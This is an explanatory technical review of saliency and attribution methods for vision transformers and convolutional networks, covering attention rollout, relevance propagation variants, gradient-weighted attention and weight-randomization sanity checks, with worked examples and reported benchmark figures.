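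We can now set p1's value vector in layer 2 to zero without changing the attention weights, because the model computes values with a different matrix from those it uses for queries and keys. The [CLS] token still gives p1 a weight of 1, but it receives 1 × 0 = 0. It also took nothing from the patches in layer 1, so neither patch contributes to the class scores, and a faithful heatmap would be blank. Raw attention is still (0, 1, 0), rollout is still (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and flow is also unchanged, because none of the three uses value vectors.

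Evidence from language models suggests that this omission matters. Ferrando and colleagues' method, ALTI, keeps rollout's multiplication across layers but replaces the attention weights with scores based on how close each token's transformed value vector comes to the attention step's output. To test it, they removed the top-ranked words and measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability, where a larger fall indicates a better explanation. On short movie reviews with the language model BERT, the fall was 0.074 for rollout, 0.134 when they used the lengths of the transformed vectors, and 0.317 for ALTI. All three methods multiply matrices across layers, so the differences come from the matrices' entries.

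### Why rollout ignores the class and the sign

Like raw attention, rollout gives the same map for every class, because it is computed only from attention matrices and the identity matrix. If the classifier's weights for "dog" and "cat" were swapped, the two logits would swap, but the attention matrices would stay the same and so would the map. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) acknowledges this but still uses rollout as a close readout of the routes information takes to [CLS].

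Rollout cannot distinguish patches that raise a class's score from patches that lower it, because all its entries are zero or positive. Suppose [CLS] gives two patches equal weight, and one adds 3 to the "dog" logit while the other subtracts 3. The two look equally bright in the rollout map. A single patch can also add 2 to the logit through one head and subtract 2 through another. Its net effect is then zero, but rollout averages the two positive weights and may mark the patch as important. Chefer and colleagues make this objection, and their method uses gradients of the class score to address it.

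### Why long products make the rows alike

Each row of $\hat A_\ell$ has nonnegative entries that sum to one, so multiplying by this matrix replaces each row of the product so far with a weighted average of that product's rows. Repeating this over many layers tends to make the rows alike.

With two tokens that always attend equally to both, each factor and the product of 12 of them are

$$\hat A=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat A^{12}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.5001&0.4999\\0.4999&0.5001\end{pmatrix}.$$

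One layer leaves a clear difference between the tokens. After 12, their rows are almost the same.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient $\kappa$, a standard quantity from the theory of Markov chains. It is half the largest total difference between any two rows. It equals 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when some pair of rows has no overlap. For rollout they derive the bound

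$$\kappa(R)\ \le\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1+\kappa(A_\ell)}{2}.$$

If every attention matrix had a coefficient of 0.5, each factor would be 0.75 and the bound after 12 layers would be about 0.03. But if every token attended only to itself, $\kappa(A_\ell)$ would be 1 in every layer and the rows would never merge. The bound therefore explains how contraction happens, but its strength in a trained model has to be measured.

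Biccari and colleagues trained transformers of 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. The coefficient of the rollout matrix, which is lower when the rows are more alike, fell from 0.17 at 3 layers to 0.00076 at 11 and 0.0000015 at 20, while prediction accuracy hardly changed. They averaged rollout over the test data before computing the coefficient. Averaging can itself make rows more alike, so the coefficient for a single input may be higher.

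*An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.0022 for the large DINOv2 model over its 24 layers, averaged over images. This means any two rows share at least 99.78 percent of their weight, so the [CLS] row of this average matrix is nearly the same as the row of a corner patch. A map that people read as showing what [CLS] used therefore mostly shows which tokens draw attention from the network as a whole. The map can still have a sharp peak, because the rows would also be identical if all tokens drew on a single patch. In some large models, background patches attract enough attention to create false peaks.

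If rollout described DINOv2 well, the model's output tokens would also be nearly identical. But its patch tokens can be used to outline objects and estimate depth, which require different answers at different places, so they must differ. The same paper concludes that the differences must come from parts of the model that rollout leaves out or simplifies: the value vectors, the MLPs, normalization and the strength of the residual connection, which DINOv2 learns separately for each channel.

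Studies disagree on whether the extra layers make rollout better or worse than raw attention on images. Chefer and colleagues ran the deletion test and its reverse on ImageNet photographs with a ViT-B. Rollout beat the last layer's attention on both, with areas under the accuracy curve of 20.05 against 23.99 in the deletion test, where lower is better, and 53.1 against 45.55 in the reverse, where higher is better. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) mostly found the opposite when using DeiT-Tiny, a much smaller model, to choose which patches to send to a server for classification. Rollout's choices gave lower accuracy than last-layer attention's unless the sender kept only a small fraction of the patches. Rollout over a selected range of layers estimated relevance better than either method. This fits the contraction account, though the omitted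 layers may simply have been less informative.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in language processing were already debating whether attention explains predictions before vision transformers existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer uses it to make the prediction. They argued that if the weights explain the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

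Attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients. Their rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.37 on IMDb movie reviews and about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. Both correlations rose to about 0.65 when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processes each word separately. They suggested that the recurrent network's vectors already mix information from many words, so the weight on a position does not apply only to the word there.

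They first shuffled the trained attention weights at random and found that for many texts the predictions barely changed. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the trained ones but kept the prediction within 0.01 of the original. In one negative review, the model had attended mainly to "waste", but weights concentrated on "was" gave essentially the same output. One exception was the hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis and changing the weights did change the prediction.

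Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and chosen new ones separately for each text. This gave the search great freedom but did not show that any trained model would attend in this way. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

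They proposed several checks. In one, they fixed the attention weights to be equal for all words. On the hockey and baseball posts, this lowered the F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) only from 0.942 to 0.934. They concluded that such datasets cannot show whether attention explains a model's predictions, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies without an adversary, and it varied a lot on some data.

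In another check, they gave the trained attention weights to a simpler classifier that sees each word without its context. On IMDb, it scored 0.905 with these weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights. Finally, they trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. They found such models, but the attention differed less from the original than the weights found by the text-by-text search. When the simple classifier used the attention weights from one of these adversarial models on IMDb, its score fell to 0.700. On the anemia records, however, the adversarial model's weights worked as well as the original ones.

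Trained attention weights usually carry information about which words matter for the task. But a model can make nearly the same predictions with clearly different attention, which Wiegreffe and Pinter say should concern anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from attention. This result may depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to train models with different attention for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

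### What carries over to images

Neither pair of researchers tested images or transformers, so their numbers don't carry over to ViTs, but their concern about mixing still applies because attention also mixes a ViT's patch tokens. Abnar and Zuidema found the same pattern in a language transformer, where the correlation between raw attention and the effect of removing words was 0.69 in the first layer and no more than 0.29 in any later layer.

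Alternative weights may be even easier to find in a vision transformer. In the recurrent networks, words could affect the output only through the single attention layer. In a ViT, the residual connection preserves what [CLS] gathered in earlier layers, so changing the last layer's weights alters only part of the final vector. Photographs also contain many nearly identical patches. If two patches of snow have the same value vector, moving attention from one to the other leaves the output unchanged. This is a harmless case of what Wiegreffe and Pinter describe, since either patch is a fair explanation of the prediction. An alternative map that moves attention from the snow to the animal is more of a problem, because it gives a different explanation of the same prediction.

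As in the experiment with the simpler classifier, DINO's attention weights are useful for a different task, in this case making object masks. To test whether DINO's own output depends on the region a mask outlines, one has to change that region, or block attention to it, and measure how the [CLS] vector changes.

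## How do transformer methods make a heatmap specific to one class?

Attention rollout produces the same map for "dog" and "cat" when a photograph shows both animals. To separate them, a method has to start from the logit of the chosen class and work backward through the model. Some methods divide the logit among the tokens, layer by layer. Others use the gradient of the logit to reweight the attention matrices, and some combine both approaches.

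### Sharing out the class score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score. It gives the chosen class an amount of relevance, usually its logit, and gives every other class zero. Each unit then passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. In a linear layer, input $i$ contributes $z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$ to unit $j$ and receives

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j .$$

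In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2, which still add up to 8. When every layer preserves the total, a property called conservation, the input scores add up to the class score. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, value conservation because it relates each score to the size of the model's output.

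Propagating relevance back from one class's output does not guarantee a map specific to that class. Chefer and colleagues tested a version of LRP that counts only positive contributions, and in photographs of two objects it gave nearly the same map for both. A likely reason is the contraction that also affects rollout. The rule divides each unit's relevance into nonnegative shares that add up to one, so after many layers the relevance tends toward the same distribution wherever it started.

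### Conservation in a transformer

Chefer and colleagues adapted the rule to transformers and used the resulting relevance to reweight the attention matrices. An earlier study of language models, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), had stopped the backward pass at the attention heads because it measured only how much each head mattered.

For an operation with input $X$ and output $L$, their general rule is

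$$R_j=\sum_i X_j\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial X_j}\,\frac{R_i}{L_i}.$$

For a linear layer, this is the proportional rule above. GELU can output negative numbers, so the method keeps only the pairs for which $x_jw_{ji}$ is not negative and divides by the sum of those products.

The rule counts relevance twice when a transformer multiplies two computed quantities, such as attention weights and value vectors, instead of an input and fixed weights. If a product $y=uv$ has relevance $R$, the rule gives $u$ a relevance of $u\cdot v\cdot R/(uv)=R$ and gives $v$ the same amount, for a total of $2R$. In a matrix multiplication, it likewise counts every product of an attention weight and a value twice, once for each factor.

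The residual connection adds two quantities. For $y=u+v$ the shares are $u/(u+v)$ and $v/(u+v)$, which sum to one, so addition conserves relevance. But the individual shares can become enormous when $u$ and $v$ nearly cancel. Chefer and colleagues give the example

$$u=\begin{pmatrix}e^a\\e^b\end{pmatrix},\qquad v=\begin{pmatrix}1-e^a\\1-e^b\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

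Both entries of $u+v$ are 1, so the relevance of $u$ is $u$ itself, and likewise for $v$. With $a=b=10$, each entry of $u$ receives about 22,026 and each entry of $v$ about −22,025. The total relevance is still 2, but these huge values propagate to the layers below.

One normalization addresses both problems. Let $U$ and $V$ be the summed relevance of the two inputs and $T$ the total that should be passed on. The method rescales the first input's relevance to

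$$\bar R^{u}=R^{u}\cdot\frac{|U|}{|U|+|V|}\cdot\frac{T}{U}$$

and treats the second in the same way. The new sums add up to $T$, and neither can be negative or exceed it. At the attention-value product, $U$ and $V$ are equal, so each factor gets half. In the example with large $a$ and $b$, all four entries become roughly 0.5.

In this last result, the entries of $v$ had negative relevance before the normalization and have positive relevance after it. The normalization restores the total and keeps the numbers small, but it can make a branch that counted against the class seem to support it.

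### From relevance to a heatmap

The backward pass yields a relevance score for every attention weight. Chefer and colleagues multiply each score by the gradient of the class output with respect to that weight, keep the positive part, average over heads and add the identity matrix for the residual connection:

$$\bar A_\ell = I+\operatorname{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A_\ell^h\odot R_\ell^h)^+\big],\qquad C=\bar A_L\,\bar A_{L-1}\cdots\bar A_1 .$$

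The [CLS] row of the product gives the heatmap, as in rollout. Replacing the positive part with the plain attention weights would give rollout.

The values in the final map no longer sum to the logit, because multiplying by the gradient, clipping negative values and adding the identity matrix all change the total. Achtibat and colleagues object that the product of gradient and relevance approximates a squared relevance. In the simplest case, where the relevance of an attention weight is the weight times its gradient, the product is $A(\nabla A)^2$. This is never negative, so clipping would remove nothing, and evidence against the class would look like evidence for it. The method's actual relevance scores are not that simple, but the example shows that conservation in the backward pass does not carry over to the final map.

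In 2020 the method still outperformed competing methods. On the ImageNet tests with ViT-B, its area under the accuracy curve in the deletion test was 17.03, compared with 20.05 for rollout and 34.06 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). In the reverse test it scored 54.16, compared with 53.1 for rollout and 41.52 for Grad-CAM (higher is better). On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn outlines, its maps classified 79.7 percent of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 73.5 percent for rollout.

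Chefer and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed or replaced. Replacing the gradient with the attention weights raised the deletion area (lower is better) from 17.03 to 18.23, and using only the last block raised it to 18.01. The last block's raw attention had scored 23.99, so most of the improvement came from reweighting that one matrix, and multiplying across blocks lowered the area by about one more point.

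### Constant attention or relevance through the softmax

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, asked where gradient times input loses relevance in a transformer. They found two places. In an attention head, a token affects the output both through its value and through the attention weights, and the second route adds a term that breaks conservation. In layer normalization, the loss is almost complete:

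$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i).$$

With a variance of 1 and the constant $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, about one millionth of the relevance gets through layer normalization. This is because layer normalization cancels any change in the overall scale of its input, so the gradient in that direction is close to zero.

One method treats the attention weights and the normalization's scaling factor as constants during the backward pass. Each head then acts as a linear layer, and ordinary gradient times input follows the layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) rule. The change takes a few lines of code, but a patch gets no credit for directing attention toward another patch.

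AttnLRP restores that credit. At the attention-value product, it gives half of each term's relevance to the attention weight and half to the value. (The normalization of Chefer and colleagues produces the same shares here.) It then sends the weight's half back through the softmax. If $Z_i$ is the score that the softmax turns into the weight $A_i$, the rule is

$$R_{Z_i}=Z_i\Big(R_{A_i}-A_i\sum_k R_{A_k}\Big).$$

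This comes from approximating the softmax as linear near the actual scores. The method splits each score's relevance equally between the query and the key, then passes that relevance back to the tokens.

Suppose a softmax has two scores, 2 and 0, so the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has a relevance of 0, the first score receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives 0. The other 0.76 is assigned to the approximation's constant term rather than to either score. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that such constants technically violate conservation unless they are counted as extra inputs.

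Conserving relevance exactly does not determine how much each input receives. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24, with relevance split equally at every multiplication. Computing (2 × 3) × 4 gives the three inputs 6, 6 and 12, while computing 2 × (3 × 4) gives them 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same, and both sets of scores add up to 24. Setting any one input to zero would lower the output by 24, so a leave-one-out test gives all three the same score.

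The same researchers compared AttnLRP with the constant-attention version on BERT, using film reviews. The constant-attention scores more closely matched the effect of removing one word at a time, especially when the researchers held attention constant in the middle and late layers. AttnLRP had done better on insertion and deletion tests. Removing one input at a time is also an imperfect standard because it undervalues duplicated evidence, such as the two snow patches in the husky example.

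Conservation has been a poor guide to faithfulness on images. In *Token Transformation Matters*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested the constant-attention method on ImageNet with DeiT. The area under the accuracy curve was 34.35 when they removed the most important pixels first and 33.24 when they removed the least important first, so the ranking was almost useless for identifying which pixels mattered. The implementation may be part of the reason. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early code for the method left the MLPs out of the relevance rules.

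Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP is more faithful than earlier methods on vision transformers. In *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) did not find this advantage on ViT-B. When the mean color replaced hidden pixels, the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve was 0.29 for AttnLRP, 0.29 for the method of Chefer and colleagues, and 0.26 for constant attention.

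### Weighting attention by gradients

A simpler approach drops relevance propagation and multiplies each attention weight by the positive part of its gradient. The best-known version, GAE, comes from a second 2021 paper by the group behind the method above. Each layer contributes the matrix

$$I+\operatorname{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A^h_\ell)^+\odot A^h_\ell\big],$$

and the method multiplies these matrices as rollout does.

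In the last layer, the gradient with respect to the weight $a_j$ from [CLS] to patch $j$ is $v_j\cdot g$, where $v_j$ is the patch's value vector and $g$ is the gradient at the head's output for [CLS]. This gradient is positive if the value vector raises the class score. Suppose [CLS] gives a weight of 0.4 to a dog patch and 0.4 to a cat patch. For the "dog" logit the gradients are 2 and −1, and for "cat" they are −1 and 2. Multiplying each weight by its gradient and setting negative products to zero gives 0.8 and 0 for "dog", and 0 and 0.8 for "cat". Rollout would use 0.4 for both patches, whichever class is being explained. A patch with a value vector of zero has a gradient of zero, so it gets no credit however much attention it receives.

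The gradient has to act on individual patches to make the heatmap specific to one class. GMAR, a related method, uses gradients only to weight each attention head before rollout. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2026) compared GMAR's patch rankings for two classes and found a difference that rounded to zero.

### Accounting for what happens to the tokens

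GAE still gives the residual connection a fixed weight of one and includes value vectors only through the gradient. TokenTM, the method of Wu and colleagues, adds a factor for how much the layer changes each token. If $e_j$ is the token before the value and output matrices act on it and $\tilde e_j$ is the result, the factor is

$$w_j=\frac{\lVert\tilde e_j\rVert}{\lVert e_j\rVert}\cdot\frac{\exp(\cos(e_j,\tilde e_j))}{\sum_k\exp(\cos(e_k,\tilde e_k))}.$$

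TokenTM multiplies each attention weight by two factors. The first is the ratio of the token vector's new length to its old one, so a background patch with an attention weight of 0.3 contributes little if its vector shrinks to a tenth of its length. The second favors tokens that keep their direction. TokenTM applies the same idea to the MLP and starts its calculation from the lengths of the input token vectors.

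Whether a token keeps its direction is a questionable sign of its importance. A head may change a token's direction sharply because the classifier relies on the new direction, and the cosine would then lower the patch's score. The fractions also add up to one over all 197 tokens, so each is about 0.005 on average. This makes attention's contribution much weaker relative to the identity matrix, regardless of how the tokens change.

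The measured gain is small. In the deletion test on ImageNet with DeiT, TokenTM scored 15.75 and GAE scored 15.88. In another test, on ViT-B, Wu and colleagues started from a one-layer version with a deletion area of 31.95. Aggregating over all layers reduced the area to 16.98, and adding the factors for length and direction reduced it to 16.18.

GradSkip, by Buratti and colleagues, estimates the strength of the residual connection for each image. In every layer, it computes the size of gradient times activation twice, once with the block's output and once with the block's input in its place. It divides relevance between attention and the residual connection in proportion to these two sizes, and gives more weight to heads with large gradients and concentrated attention. GradSkip scored 0.45 on insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.29 for AttnLRP. But because it uses absolute values, its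 heatmap doesn't show whether a patch supports or opposes the class.

### Keeping evidence against the class

BiCAM keeps the sign. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, score each patch by

$$m_j=\sum_{\ell}\sum_h a_j^{\ell,h}\,\big(v_j^{\ell,h}\cdot g^{\ell,h}\big),$$

where the first sum covers the last two thirds of the layers. Apart from a softening of the attention weights, each term is the attention weight times its gradient, as in GAE. BiCAM omits the clipping, uses only the attention from [CLS], and adds layers instead of multiplying them.

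For a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" colors the elephant red for support and the zebra blue for opposition. The map for "zebra" reverses the colors. Blue means that slightly strengthening the patch's contribution would lower the class score, but this does not prove that the score would rise if the zebra were absent. The blue regions also roughly show where the other objects are. On COCO photographs, the average overlap was 0.11 between the blue regions and the other objects, compared with 0.30 between the red regions and the chosen object.

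Su and Luo define faithfulness as the area under the score curve when they remove the least important patches first, minus the area when they remove the most important first. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, BiCAM scored 0.382, AGCAM 0.369, an LRP-based method 0.340 and rollout 0.269. AGCAM combines gradients with attention but discards negative evidence. BiCAM's lead over AGCAM comes entirely from removing the least important patches first. In the ordinary deletion test, which removes the most important patches first and where lower is better, AGCAM scored 0.161 and BiCAM 0.165.

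Su and Luo chose the settings whose heatmaps best matched the objects, although other settings gave more faithful heatmaps. On PASCAL VOC photographs, using all 12 layers instead of 8 raised faithfulness from 0.463 to 0.475 but reduced the overlap with the object from 0.370 to 0.284. Softening the attention weights more strongly raised faithfulness to 0.490 and reduced the overlap to 0.206.

### Steering rollout toward a class

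Decision-aware propagation (DAP), by Jo and colleagues, inserts a Grad-CAM map into rollout. It rescales the Grad-CAM scores to run from 0 to 1, gives [CLS] a score of 1 and calls the result $d$. Each layer's matrix becomes

$$T_{ij}=\frac{(A_{ij}+I_{ij})\,d_j}{\sum_k (A_{ik}+I_{ik})\,d_k}.$$

DAP weights the attention to each patch by the patch's Grad-CAM score. If a background patch scores zero, DAP blocks every path through it, even if the patch's token has picked up information about the dog from elsewhere.

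Most of DAP's class information therefore depends on Grad-CAM being right. Jo and colleagues tried a simpler version that runs ordinary rollout and multiplies the finished map by $d$. On ViT-B, keeping only the top tenth of patches from this map preserved 62.9 percent of the class probability, nearly as much as the 63.3 percent for full DAP, which puts the class signal into every layer.

### What the methods assume about the model

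Methods that multiply attention matrices need every layer to have the same tokens. They also need one token, normally [CLS], whose row in the product becomes the heatmap. Swin meets neither condition because it merges patches between stages and has no [CLS] token.

| Method | Source of class information | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | Relevance and gradients | A [CLS] row, a fixed set of tokens, and an identity matrix for the residual connection |
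| Constant attention | Relevance | Attention weights and normalization scales can count as fixed |
| AttnLRP | Relevance | A suitable backward rule for every operation |
| GAE | Gradients | As for Chefer and colleagues, without the relevance rules |
| TokenTM | Gradients | As for GAE, and changes in length and direction indicate importance |
| GradSkip | Gradients | Patch tokens that receive a gradient in the layer where it starts |
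| BiCAM | Gradients | Later layers hold the class evidence, and patches contribute separately |
| DAP | Grad-CAM | A [CLS] row and a layer where Grad-CAM works |

Nishankar and colleagues ran AttnLRP only on the plain ViT-B/16, because AttnLRP's software has no specific rules for the attention in Swin, EfficientViT and the three other transformer designs they tested. Su and Luo adapted BiCAM to Swin by using Swin's averaged output and last two stages, but they show only example maps for it.

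Like Grad-CAM, every method that assigns a token's score to its original patch assumes that the token still mainly describes that patch. LRP can avoid this assumption by propagating relevance back to the input, where each token contains only its own patch.

### Is a class-specific map more faithful?

Jo and colleagues measured class sensitivity by comparing how a method ranks the patches for the predicted class and for the runner-up. A score of 0 means the two rankings are identical, and 1 means they are reversed. The paper prints the formula as $1-\rho/2$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation, but its score of 0 for rollout fits only $(1-\rho)/2$. The results below are for ViT-B on 800 ImageNet photographs. LeGrad uses gradients of the attention maps in several layers, while CDAM uses gradients and attention only in the final block.

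| Method | Class sensitivity | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.000 | 0.397 | 0.654 |
| GMAR | 0.000 | 0.396 | 0.653 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.027 | 0.309 | 0.703 |
| AGCAM | 0.110 | 0.235 | 0.759 |
| LeGrad | 0.146 | 0.242 | 0.754 |
| DAP | 0.259 | 0.249 | 0.755 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.262 | 0.248 | 0.748 |
| CDAM | 0.303 | 0.484 | 0.745 |

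CDAM's maps changed most with the class, but they did worse than rollout in the deletion test. AGCAM did best on both the deletion and insertion tests, although its class sensitivity was less than half of Grad-CAM's. On the larger ViT-L, Chefer et al.'s method was class-sensitive (0.092) but did worse than rollout on both deletion (0.609 against 0.564, where lower is better) and insertion (0.632 against 0.694, where higher is better).

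A map can change with the class for bad reasons, such as noise in the gradient. It can also stay the same for good reasons. If a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow, an unsigned map should highlight the snow for both classes, while a signed map should reverse its colors from one class to the other.

Class information matters more when a photograph contains several objects that the model recognizes from different evidence. In tests by Su and Luo, BiCAM beat rollout in faithfulness by 0.11 on ImageNet, where each photograph has one label, by 0.31 on PASCAL VOC photographs with two classes, and by 0.26 on similar photographs from COCO. The LRP-based method discards negative evidence but still beat rollout by 0.25 on PASCAL VOC. Most of the gain on these photographs therefore seems to come from separating the classes, and a smaller part from keeping negative evidence.

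## Do saliency maps change when the model's weights are randomized?

Every heatmap method described so far also runs on an untrained network, because the formulas need only weights, activations and gradients, which a network with random weights also has. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods by comparing each one's map for a trained network with its map for a copy whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. If the two maps look alike, the map depends little on what the network learned.

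One network estimated children's ages from bone X-rays. Guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive gradients, produced virtually the same saliency map for the trained network as for one with completely random weights. A doctor therefore couldn't use the map to learn how the trained network judges age.

### The reasoning behind the test

The gradient of a linear model with respect to its input consists of the model's weights, so changing the weights changes the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues argue that a heatmap for a deep network should also depend on the weights, at least if it is used for debugging. Any fault the network learned in training is stored in its weights, so a map that does not depend on them cannot reveal it.

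Every explanation method has invariances, meaning changes to the model or data that leave its map the same. An invariance rules a method out only if it conflicts with the purpose of the map. A heatmap that doesn't depend on the weights could still reveal something about the architecture, since even an untrained convolutional network processes images in a structured way, but people rarely use heatmaps for that. If a map does change when the weights are randomized, that shows only that it depends on them somehow.

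### Seventeen steps from top to bottom

The main experiment used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Adebayo and colleagues first randomized the parameters of the layer that outputs the logits and recomputed the heatmaps. They then did the same to the block below, leaving the top layer random, and continued down to the input until no trained parameters were left after 17 steps. They call this cascading randomization.

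In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others at their trained weights. This shows how much the map depends on that layer alone, whereas each step of the cascade also includes the effect of randomizing the layers above. They repeated both versions on small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

They used four measures to compare each new map with the original:

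- Rank correlation without signs orders the pixels by the absolute size of their scores.
- Rank correlation with signs orders them from the most positive score to the most negative.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local patterns in small windows, here 5 pixels wide.
- HOG, short for histogram of oriented gradients, records the directions of edges in cells of 16 by 16 pixels. The score is the correlation between the two maps' records.

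Rank correlations computed with and without signs can differ widely. Suppose four pixels score 4, −3, 2 and −1 before randomization and −4, −3, 2 and 1 after it. The absolute values are the same, so their rank correlation is 1, but the rank correlation of the signed scores is −0.2. Maps that show only absolute values would look identical, even though the first and last pixels have switched between supporting and opposing the class.

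To find out how unrelated maps would score, Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps for 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four similarity measures were within 0.005 of zero. This is a low baseline, because two unrelated smooth maps can resemble each other more than either resembles noise.

### Which maps changed

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as more of the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed at any step, on any of the networks. Randomizing any single layer gave the same result.

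One explanation, from a theoretical analysis that Adebayo and colleagues cite, is that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image and, under certain conditions, does so even with random weights. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this reconstruction by the coarse Grad-CAM map, so it keeps the fine detail even when the Grad-CAM part changes.

The result for Grad-CAM depends on the measure. By SSIM, its maps stayed close to the originals, with scores in the same high range as those of guided backpropagation. This may be because an enlarged Grad-CAM map is nearly flat inside a 5-pixel window, leaving little pattern to compare.

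With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomized. The maps also stayed fairly similar to the originals when measured by SSIM, HOG, or the correlation of absolute values. But the correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so the maps' division into evidence for and against the class was no longer related to the original.

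Multiplication by the input explains this. Suppose randomization turns the gradient $g_i$ at each pixel into a random number that is equally likely to be positive or negative and has the same typical size everywhere. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over such random numbers, the scores satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[x_i g_i] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|x_i g_i| = |x_i|\;\mathbb{E}\,|g_i| .$$

The signs of the scores carry no information, but their sizes follow the image's pixel values, so a map of the absolute scores is a grainy copy of the input. Adebayo and colleagues checked this by multiplying images by random vectors instead of gradients. The structure of the input dominated the product, especially in images whose pixels are mostly zero, such as a white digit on a black background.

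Later studies on convolutional networks have not always reached the same conclusions. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) used a more demanding baseline than noise. On chest X-rays, a method passed if its maps for the trained and randomized networks had a lower SSIM (structural similarity) than its maps for randomly paired images. Grad-CAM passed once the whole network was randomized, but so did guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

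*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, ran the cascade on 40 images of apple leaves and measured the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomization. Randomizing only the classifier reduced the correlation to 0.39 for Grad-CAM but left it at 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad's correlation was 0.81 after the last block was also randomized, and fell to 0.32 only when earlier blocks were too. SmoothGrad therefore depends on the network's weights, but very little on those of the classifier, which turns features into a diagnosis.

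### Training on shuffled labels

Nobody would use a network with random weights, so Adebayo and colleagues also tested networks that had been trained in the ordinary way, but on wrong labels. They shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion MNIST training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7. They trained each network until it got more than 95 percent of these labels right, which it could do only by memorizing the images. The networks did no better than chance on new images.

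A network trained on randomly assigned labels has learned a lot about its training images but nothing about what makes a 3 a 3. A heatmap that looks the same for this network and a properly trained one cannot be explaining the relationship between images and labels. The paper gives the example of a model trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its explanations match those of a model trained on the real diagnoses, they don't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

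Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but they still looked plausible because they gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated gradients and gradient times input again changed mainly in sign, and the digit's shape stayed clear. An analyst could easily mistake one of these maps for a sensible explanation, even though the network cannot read digits.

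### Edges without learning

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output for three photographs with the heatmaps for Inception v3, and several looked very similar. The closest matches came from guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps also hardly changed when the model's weights were randomized. These methods still produced similar maps when the researchers blacked out everything in an image except its edges.

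An edge map outlines the object, so it can look like a good explanation even when the network classified the photograph by its background.

A small network shows how edges can get into a gradient map without any learning. It slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over a grayscale image $x$, applies a ReLU to each response and adds up the results:

$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big).$$

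Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 where it is negative. Away from the border of the image, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\; w_{km}.$$

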